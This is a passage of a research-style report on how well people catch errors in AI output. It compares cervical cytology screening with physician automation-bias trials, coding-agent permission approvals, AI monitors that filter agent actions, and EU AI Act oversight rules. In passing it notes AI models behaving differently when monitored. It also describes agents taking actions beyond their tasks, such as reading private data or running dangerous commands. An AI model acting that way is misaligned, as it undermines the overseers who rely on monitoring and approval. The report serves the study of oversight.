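The change also affects how well the American authorisation study applies to routine work. Experts judged 36% of its slides abnormal, so the readers' task was closer to reading slides from HPV-positive women than to screening everyone. Readers who use Genius where most slides are normal may miss a larger share of abnormal slides than the study's readers did.

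A missed slide also does less harm after a positive HPV test, because the laboratory already knows that the woman is at higher risk. In 2019 the UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) recommended checking women with a positive HPV test and negative cytology again after 12 months. A woman whose only test was a negative smear might wait three years for her next one.

AI may be particularly useful for choosing which HPV-positive women need colposcopy. Stanek-Widera and colleagues describe a system by Wentzensen and colleagues that automatically reads slides stained for two proteins linked to precancer. It detected 88.1% of cases of CIN3 or worse, with a specificity of 61.5%. It would have sent 41.9% of the women for colposcopy, while ordinary cytology would have sent 60.1%. In another study they summarise, AI-assisted reading of HPV-positive women's slides was more sensitive and more specific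 than manual reading, and junior cytopathologists benefited most.

### The British decision

Britain has not yet approved deep-learning cytology for its screening programmes. In November 2023 the UK National Screening Committee accepted digital pathology as a safe alternative to the microscope for tissue samples in breast, bowel and cervical screening, but it excluded cytology (UK NSC (2023)). Two years later it asked for a summary of the evidence on digital cytology, which is on its workplan for 2026 to 2027, according to draft minutes from UK NSC (2026). In March, UK NSC (2026) reported that the committee had also met ten organisations developing new cervical screening tests and equipment.

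The Institute of Biomedical Science, the professional body for British laboratory scientists, wants faster progress. In a July 2026 position paper, published while the committee's assessment was still under way, it argued that the evidence already justifies controlled use in NHS laboratories with independent evaluation. Ireland's national screening laboratory is running its own feasibility study, which Wright (2026) describes in *Exploring AI in cervical screening*.

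Staff shortages are a large part of the case for adoption. The British Association for Cytopathology's *New study highlights the potential of AI-assisted digital cytology* reports a modelling estimate that AI-assisted cytology would cut the staff time needed to review and report slides in the English programme by almost 70%. But the IBMS notes that the modelling assumes equal diagnostic performance, so it cannot show whether readers working that much faster would miss more disease. An NHS evaluation could test this by having people read a sample of the same slides in full, then reopening the galleries for any disease the assisted readers had missed.

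## How well do people catch errors in the outputs of current AI systems?

Researchers who study language models, the text-generating software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have shown people wrong outputs and counted how many they accept, a test that cytology lacked. The results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. In one experiment, physicians who had already reached the right answer kept it about two times in three when the model gave a wrong one. In another, paid testers stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands from a coding agent, a language model that can run programs and change files.

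The two kinds of miss from cytology also apply here, though less neatly. A reviewer can make something like a location error when a model leaves out the right diagnosis, or when a permission request doesn't show what a command will do. Accepting a wrong diagnosis or dangerous command that is shown on the screen is closer to an interpretation error.

### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half got unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with the unaltered suggestions and 73.3% with the altered ones. After adjustment, the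 gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, it was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which the advice contained no planted errors. If the planted errors did no harm in those three, the loss in the other three was about twice the average, or roughly 28 points in score and 37 points in first-choice diagnosis. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice was probably larger still, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model.

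The wrong suggestions were clearly visible, so these were interpretation errors. But the trial had no group working without AI, so good advice may account for part of the gap, as in the mammogram-rating experiment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered on their own. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change theirs. The researchers didn't plant errors in CORA's answers because it made enough without them. The physicians' average accuracy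 rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. The physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these (64.6%, interval 51% to 78%) and gave it up in 17 (35.4%). In another 171 decisions, the physician had been wrong and the model was right, and the physicians switched to the right answer in 110 (64.3%). They therefore accepted good corrections nearly twice as often as bad ones, which is better than blind deference, but they still gave up some right answers when the model was wrong.

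Whether the physicians yielded depended heavily on the citations. They judged whether each cited source supported the model's answer, and were instructed to ignore whether they agreed with that answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Model right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | Model wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the model | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
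| None supported the model | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting a supported answer was reasonable on average, because the model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 66% of the rest. But a citation works as a check only if the reader can tell when it doesn't support the claim. The table may also exaggerate how much the citations themselves mattered. The physicians rated them after reading the model's answer, and a physician already persuaded by the answer would probably rate its sources generously.

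### Specialists who caught most of the errors

Pathologists did much better in a crossover trial of an image model for lung pathology. They saw a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) counts only 12 in which they adopted the model's error and did worse as a result. That one-in-ten rate probably understates how often they deferred to the model, since they would have got some of the 120 wrong without it, and those readings couldn't get worse. Even so, it is far below the 35% of right answers that Chanda's physicians gave up.

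Cardiologists who supervised AMIE, a medical language model, also noticed most of its invented statements, according to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists reported clinically significant inventions in 6.5% of its responses, and the combination of model and cardiologist made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists couldn't report inventions they overlooked, so they may have caught a smaller share than the paper suggests. Many of the inventions were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex.

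The difference may be partly due to how easily each group could check the output. A pathologist has the tissue and a cardiologist has the patient's scan report, but a physician who is unsure about a rare skin disease has little to check a confident, referenced answer against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. This explanation remains a guess because the studies differ in many other ways, including the model, the specialty and the rarity of errors.

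Nearly all of this evidence comes from exercises. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies used fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations. Physicians might check more carefully with a real patient, or less carefully at the end of a long clinic.

### What the model left out

Many serious errors in AI medical advice are omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on questions that generalist physicians had sent to specialists. Depending on the model, following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. A physician can therefore check every line of the advice, find nothing wrong, and still miss a severe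 error.

*For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in medical notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, so people can be good at correcting text that is there. Omissions may be harder to catch here too, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu diagnosed five patients each, first alone and then with a list of the ten diagnoses that ChatGPT-o1 thought most likely. The lists helped less experienced physicians but made no significant difference to specialists. When the list didn't include the patient's disease, the physicians often failed to improve, and some did worse than they had alone. Omitting the disease is about as close as a list of diagnoses can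 come to a location error, although the physicians were free to consider diagnoses that weren't listed.

Physicians using AI also often left out good recommendations it had given them. In the randomised part of the NOHARM study, 101 American physicians wrote 606 treatment plans, some with conventional resources only and others with access to GPT-5.4 or any tool they liked. Those with AI did better than those without it, but they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone, partly because of these omissions. If the plans had included the missing recommendations, they would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the AI's.

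This is more like the misses in Manchester than like automation bias. Sánchez describes an earlier trial with a similar outcome, in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Urging reviewers to be more sceptical could easily make this kind of error worse.

Some faults are visible only across many outputs. In the 2024 study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach had 260 people review job applicants' scores from a simulated hiring algorithm. About 60% of those who saw ethnically biased scores didn't notice the bias when asked about it. Yet the group that saw biased scores changed more of them than the group that saw unbiased scores, so reviewers may have corrected individual scores without recognising the pattern.

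### Did explanations help?

Having the model explain its reasoning might help reviewers find its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a scan. A control group had no AI, and the other three groups saw GPT-4's uncorrected output, each in a different format.

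| What GPT-4 showed | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) | Share who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

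Where the last column gives a range, the figure depends on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. They may instead have done better because the advice was slightly better, or because they were more willing to accept correct advice.

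The team tried to allow for the differences in the model's accuracy in two ways. In a regression, the reasoning format still did better, but the format made no significant difference in cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. The second analysis left out many of the cases where AI help mattered most, so neither analysis settles whether the reasoning format itself helped.

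The model's ranked list had the clearest effect, and it was harmful. When the first entry was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that diagnosis more than twice as often as radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis repeated it. The list might have been expected to keep them open-minded, because physicians routinely list alternative diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. The wrong cases weren't the same in each format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes alone, but it's hard to explain the whole difference that way.

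Other attempts to use explanations to fix the problem had disappointing results. In Yu's study, physicians saw ChatGPT-o1's reasoning after its list and before giving their final answer, but bad lists still often failed to help them or left them worse off. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

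### Training reviewers, or making them decide first

Every physician in the trial in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. The planted errors still misled them, so a hospital can't treat a training certificate as proof that its staff will catch the model's mistakes. The course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

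Asking people for their own judgement before they see the model's answer seems a stronger safeguard, and the cervical studies gave it some support, but it doesn't always stop people from abandoning a right answer. The physicians in Chanda's study all recorded their own answer first, and they still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers after seeing the model's. Recording an answer first may have prevented some other reversals, but neither this study nor Yu's could measure that, because neither had a comparison group who saw the model's answer from the start.

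Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a 2026 randomised trial, which *AI Consilium* also summarises. Physicians made better diagnoses than with conventional resources whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but physicians and AI together did not reliably beat the AI alone. A safeguard has to let through fewer of the model's errors, and better average accuracy doesn't show whether either order did.

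### Programmers checking AI-written code

The evidence on code is less direct. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers who use coding agents. It covers 203 respondents, after nearly two-thirds of the submissions were discarded as incomplete, rushed, duplicated or otherwise unreliable. Many respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, but 61% of this group also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

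That is a gap in what people review as well as in how carefully they review it. An agent might read a file of passwords or delete some data while writing good code, and the code the developer later inspects may contain no trace of this. For the developer, this would be a location error, because the mistake is not in the code under review. The permission request was the developer's only chance to catch it.

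Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents, or about worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may be more likely both to hear about incidents and to be tired of approval prompts.

Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose work is summarised in the survey, found that developers struggled to review unfamiliar code from agents and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. They would then miss any fault that the tests didn't cover. In an older experiment, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. None of these findings gives the share of faults that reviewers catch. To measure that, researchers need to use code with known bugs rather than developers' descriptions of their own habits.

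### Approving what an agent wants to do

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work.

The 97% figure doesn't by itself show that anyone is careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. People may also send back a plan because they would prefer a different approach. The number of users who avoid the requests altogether is better evidence of fatigue. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

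To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

The command was on the screen, so these were interpretation errors, or perhaps the testers barely read it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This drop is consistent with both fatigue and the prevalence effect, because each tester had seen a long run of harmless requests and only one dangerous one. Part of the drop could also be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, and so make up more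 of the later group.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have cared less than they normally would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most permission requests with an automated check. Still, the effect is so large that developers would have to be several times more careful with their own work for the conclusion to change much.

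In other cases, even a careful reader couldn't have known what they were approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle such requests, draws on earlier security research to argue that showing people a prompt doesn't ensure that they understand it.

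### Clearer requests for everyday users

People do better when the request describes the consequences in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what those tasks required.

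Some participants approved or refused each action themselves. For others, a second language model let eight harmless actions through and referred the participant to the remaining ten, including all seven extra ones. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| How participants controlled the assistant | Requests per person | Extra actions blocked | Extra actions approved when asked |
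|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Decided on actions the second model referred | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The first group worked in a short session, with clear descriptions and many actions worth refusing, and blocked more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did. Their approvals depended on the action, with only 21% approving a public post about the user's travels and 88% approving a phone call to confirm a flight. Approving that call is hardly a mistake, so the table overstates how often people made serious mistakes.

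Writing rules gave less protection, mainly because people put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions when asked. Another 15 extra actions ran under "allow" rules without individual review. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison with the other two groups is less reliable.

### Help from a second AI

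A second AI can help a reviewer by pointing out possible faults, choosing what the reviewer sees, or making the decision itself. In 2024, OpenAI published work on the first approach, in which a model wrote critiques of code. Yan's experiment and Anthropic's data concern the other two.

In Yan's experiment, the second model nearly halved the number of requests without hiding any of the extra actions, so it caused no location errors. Extra actions rose from 39% to 70% of the requests. People then refused a slightly smaller share of the extra actions, a difference that chance could explain, although the prevalence effect suggests they should have refused a larger share. The model gave no reasons for referring an action, and participants saw the same neutral description as everyone else. A critique would have explained what was wrong with the action, which might help more with errors that people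 look at but fail to recognize.

Anthropic went further and let an automated check block commands by itself. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Requiring a command to pass both the check and the testers would have stopped only six more. As with the slides that FocalPoint passed, people did worse on the cases that the machine had missed. The testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

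A check that refused every command would stop all 1,053 dangerous ones, so the false-alarm rate matters too. Anthropic doesn't give that rate for the experiment, though it reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included at least one block. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Another model graded the harm, and because users had chosen their own settings, different habits or kinds of work could explain some of that difference.

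Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

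## Does the cytology evidence apply to reviewing frontier AI?

The cytology evidence suggests that people who review frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) will overlook a sizeable share of the faults that a machine shows them. The reliability of this prediction depends on how similar the two jobs are. Some of the conditions that probably caused misses in the laboratory also exist in AI review, but the machines, faults and consequences are very different.

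### What the two jobs have in common

In both jobs, people look for something rare, and a harmful action by a well-behaved AI agent is probably much rarer than precancer in a screening laboratory. This similarity supports the prediction more than any other similarity does, because the prevalence effect isn't specific to cells. But at least 2% of the pictures were abnormal in every experiment with cytologists, so the results don't show how many faults people would miss if only one in 1,000 actions were faulty.

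When people review frontier AI, a machine also filters the material first. Developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). A worrying finding can trigger either an automatic safeguard or a human review, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). In a human review, the reviewer can catch only what the monitor has passed on, as in guided screening, so the same detection formula applies.

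An AI monitor flags only what looks suspicious, whereas the cytology machines selected fields from every slide. A flag therefore gives the reviewer more information than a selected field did. Reviewers might defer to flags, or start to ignore them after a long run of false alarms. The cytology trials provide little evidence about either reaction.

Pressure to work faster also strengthens the prediction. Laboratories used the time that guidance saved to get through more slides, and a company that pays people to check an agent has the same incentive. Agents can also produce actions much faster than anyone can read them. When screeners in Indianapolis sped up, they skipped optional checks and stopped consulting colleagues, and hurried reviewers in almost any job could do the same.

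Most of an agent's actions may go unread, as FocalPoint's lowest-risk slides did. The low rate of disease in those slides shows that a good filter can leave many slides unread while missing little disease, but it doesn't suggest that an AI monitor would do equally well. A company would have to check some of the unread actions to find out.

### Open-ended faults and uncertain answers

Screeners look for one family of cell changes, which textbooks name and illustrate. A reviewer of AI may have to notice a factual mistake, an unauthorised action or an agent pursuing a strategy that nobody approved. AISI includes all three among the things monitoring should detect, and training examples can't cover every form they could take. This weakens the inference from cytology, because the rate at which screeners recognise abnormal cells is little guide to how often a reviewer would notice a bug in a program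 or a gap in a legal argument.

The open-ended task is probably harder, though. In the trials that Sánchez reviews, AI support improved detection when the task was narrow. Software that marked possible growths during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI support raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% while specificity stayed at 98.5%. But in the earlier trial, physicians working through complex written cases did no better with GPT-4. Spotting some faults in AI output is closer to a narrow task. If the reviewer reads the output, a command to erase a disk should be easier to recognise than a pale cell among thousands of normal ones.

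The inference from cytology to AI review is also weaker because many kinds of AI output have no settled right answer. A biopsy can show that a screener missed precancer, but no equivalent test can show that a reviewer was wrong to accept a research plan or a policy recommendation. Experts may disagree about whether the output was faulty, and nobody can calculate a miss rate without first deciding what counts as a miss. For these kinds of output, it will be hard to find out whether reviewers do better or worse than screeners.

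People who review one case at a time may not notice how badly a system is doing, even when the right answer eventually becomes known. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked 38,455 hospital stays and found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Each clinician saw only single alerts, and examining one more carefully would not have revealed these error rates.

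### Machines that give reasons and keep changing

PAPNET and the guided microscopes selected cells and left the screener to judge them, whereas a language model may write the whole answer and then give reasons for it. Sánchez suggests that checking therefore takes more effort, because a reader can inspect a marked area of an image quickly, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Nobody has tested this directly. If it's right, reviewers of text have more reason than screeners had to accept an answer without checking it properly.

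The cytology record has almost no evidence about persuasion, so it can't predict how many people will accept a well-argued mistake. Other medical experiments are more useful. In one that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they were told it came from an AI system or a human expert. People may therefore be responding to confident advice, whatever its source. A model's explanation may not protect them, because a persuasive one can raise trust without helping a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

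Another reason for caution is that AI models change faster than machines for screening smears. The MAVARIC contract began in August 2005, and Kitchener and colleagues published their full report in January 2011. The machines they tested were still in use, but an AI company that waited more than five years for such a trial would have replaced its model many times. A new model may make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to see, so the reviewers' recognition rate could change even if the reviewers have not.

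Reviewers may also lose skill once they work with AI. Sánchez summarises a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In procedures done without AI, they found adenomas 28.4% of the time before their centres began using AI routinely and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared the three months before with the three months after, so a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. If reviewers lose skill this way, a test in their first month would overstate how well they do later.

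A slide looks the same whether or not anyone examines it, so a random sample of unread slides is a fair test of the rest. But according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary, the institute's December 2026 report found that AI models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

The consequences of a miss also differ. A woman whose precancer goes unnoticed will often have another test before it can become cancer. But if an agent is about to delete the only copy of a database or email a confidential file to a stranger, the reviewer has only one chance to stop it. A miss rate that is tolerable in a screening programme might be unacceptable for such actions. The difference matters much less for actions that are easy to undo.

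### An example with 10,000 agent actions

Suppose a company's AI agents take 10,000 actions in a day, 20 of them harmful. A filter holds back 500 actions for human review, including 18 of the harmful ones. The other 9,500 go ahead unread. The reviewers see each of the 500 in full, so the middle term of the detection formula is 1. If they recognise 90% of the harmful actions they see:

share stopped = (1 − 0.10) × 1 × 0.90 = 0.81

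The company stops 16.2 of the 20 harmful actions on an average day. If the reviewers recognise only 60%, it stops 10.8.

| | Reviewers recognise 90% | Reviewers recognise 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| Missed because the filter let them through | 2 | 2 |
| Missed by the reviewers | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Stopped if the filter caught all 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Stopped if the reviewers recognised everything shown | 18 | 18 |

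Perfecting the filter and perfecting the reviewers would help equally if the reviewers were already good. With weak reviewers, a perfect filter would stop only 1.2 more harmful actions, while perfect reviewers would stop 7.2 more. Even raising weak reviewers' recognition rate from 60% to 70% would stop 1.8 more harmful actions, a bigger gain than a perfect filter would bring.

A company that measured only its filter would not know this. It could report that the filter catches 90% of harmful actions, which is true in both columns, and then spend its money raising that figure to 95%.

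Flagging more actions could even make the review less effective. Suppose the company loosens the filter so that it holds back 1,000 actions, including 19 of the harmful ones. At 30 seconds each, the reviewers' work would grow from about four hours to more than eight. If the extra work reduced the share of these harmful actions that they recognised from 60% to below 57%, the company would stop fewer harmful actions than it did with the stricter filter.

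The second term of the formula drops below 1 when the reviewer can't see what makes an action harmful, as when a request shows a script's name but not its contents. If a third of the 18 harmful actions were presented this way, the reviewers could recognise at most 12, however carefully they worked, and the remedy would be a better display.

The unread pile is hard to check by sampling, because only two of its 9,500 actions are harmful. A reviewer who examined 500 at random, and recognised any harmful action among them, would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. The company would have to combine samples from many days to learn how many harmful actions its filter was missing, and by then it might be using a different model.

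### When the filter and the reviewers miss the same cases

The example so far has used the same recognition rate for the two harmful actions that the filter missed. Reviewers may do worse on those, since an action that the filter classes as harmless may also look harmless to a person. If reviewers recognised 60% of the harmful actions that the filter flagged but only 10% of the two it missed, a perfect filter would bring the total recognised to 11, not 12. Having people read all 9,500 unflagged actions would also bring the total to 11, but would take 19 times the original amount of reading.

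Shared blind spots matter most when a company counts the filter and the reviewer as two independent checks. Suppose the filter blocks everything it flags, and people read the rest. The filter misses 10% of harmful actions, and reviewers miss 40% on average. If the two checks failed independently, 4% of harmful actions would get past both (0.10 × 0.40). But if reviewers miss 90% of the harmful actions that the filter misses, 9% get through (0.10 × 0.90), more than twice as many as the company would expect from multiplying the average miss rates.

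In the original arrangement, where people see only flagged actions, the overlap makes the simple calculation too low. If reviewers found 60% of all harmful actions in a representative test but only 10% of those the filter misses, they would find about 66% of the flagged ones, so the company would stop slightly more harmful actions than calculated. To use the formula correctly, the company needs to measure recognition on flagged actions, not on a general test set.

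A person and a machine can miss the same case for two reasons. The case may be hard for both, such as a slide with a handful of pale cells or a harmful command that resembles routine maintenance. The person may also search less carefully after learning that the machine found nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that supports the second explanation. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The same people read the same cases both ways, so difficulty alone can't explain the drop. However, the study was small and used an unusually large number of AI errors.

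A company can reduce this influence by hiding the filter's result from some reviewers. Cases that are hard for both the filter and the reviewers need a check that fails on different cases, perhaps one that examines what an action did instead of how the request was worded. A second AI monitor may add less than you would expect from its accuracy if it comes from the same developer or was trained on similar data.

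Anthropic's testers did worse on the dangerous commands that its automated check had missed, and the more likely reason is that those commands were harder to judge. The check's verdict presumably didn't influence the testers, since the company compared their results with the check's afterwards, on the same commands.

### The case that the record transfers

Manchester's screeners had advantages that many reviewers of AI lack. They had trained for a single kind of judgement, they could refer doubtful slides to senior colleagues, and the abnormal cells often appeared in more than one field. They also didn't have to resist arguments from the machine. Yet in most of the misses that were reviewed, the machine had shown them the abnormal cells. The argument is that if people overlook faults under those conditions, less specialised reviewers with vaguer instructions and more persuasive machines probably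 will too.

This argument assumes only that the misses have general causes, not that the two jobs are identical, and rarity, monotony and haste are plausible causes of that kind. The argument also fits the more direct evidence that physicians and paid testers have accepted many wrong outputs from current AI systems.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that reviewing AI is harder in every respect. A dangerous command may be easier to spot than an abnormal cell, and code reviewers can run a program in a test environment to see what it does, while a screener has no similar way to test a cell. The argument also relies on Manchester, the large comparison with the worst results. Guided screeners there found 92% as many cases as manual readers did, so human review worked fairly well even in that trial.

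### The case that it is too specific

One objection to the comparison is that results from one laboratory didn't reliably hold in another. With guidance, the number of detected cases was lower in Manchester, higher in Sydney and little changed in Scotland. The slides, the stain and the staff all seem to have affected the results. If researchers can't predict the effect of the same machine in a different laboratory, they have little hope of using screeners' judgments of cells to predict how an engineer will judge an AI agent's actions.

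Several likely causes of misses in Manchester were also physical, such as cells at the edge of a field, and have no obvious counterpart in reading a proposed email. The important worries about frontier AI, such as persuasive answers and actions that hide their effects, barely arose in cytology. Researchers can now test those worries directly with planted errors, so studying a thirty-year-old medical technology may seem pointless.

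This objection is a good reason not to apply cytology's numbers to AI review, such as the illustrative estimate that Manchester's screeners recognised 91% of the cases shown to them. It is a weaker reason to ignore the cytology record. Most experiments on AI review are short exercises in which nothing real is at stake. The cytology trials followed routine work for years and checked it against tissue samples and, in Finland, cancer registries. They show that experienced staff doing their normal jobs can keep missing things the machine has presented to them, which a 75-minute exercise can't establish. They also show how to find such misses, by going back to what the machine presented.

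### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under paragraph 4(b), quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. The Act's term for this is "automation bias", and the provision applies particularly to systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions.

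Other parts of the article require that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

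Whether a system is "high-risk" depends on how it is used, so a powerful model isn't automatically in that category. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. A frontier model inside a recruitment tool could therefore come under Article 14, while the same model helping a programmer might not.

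Article 14 calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but most of the Manchester misses that were reviewed probably had other causes, which a warning about deferring to the machine would not address. The article sets no minimum detection rate, no daily limit on how many outputs a person reviews, and no duty to test reviewers with known errors. A provider could therefore explain automation bias to every overseer and still not know how many faults they catch.

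Legal scholars have made related criticisms. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The organisation that uses the system decides how fast people must work and how many cases they get, and the cytology evidence suggests these decisions matter. The paper also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to enable awareness of the bias, since a regulator can inspect a training manual more easily than a reviewer's state of mind.

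Lisbon Public Law, an academic blog, goes further, arguing that "effectively overseen" implies constant supervision, which research on complacency shows people can't sustain. That reading seems too strict, because paragraph 3 lets oversight vary with the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider could presumably meet the requirement with a filter and selective human review, but someone would need to measure both to know whether the oversight was effective.

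*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms of the bias. In the weak form, people follow a machine's cue, or the lack of one, without consulting readily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. Warning reviewers to check might reduce the weak form if they have time to do so. It would probably do less for people who have already seen the evidence and still trust the machine more.

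None of this is in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

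Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption may also not last long for products built on frontier models, because replacing the model could count as a significant design change and make Article 14 apply.
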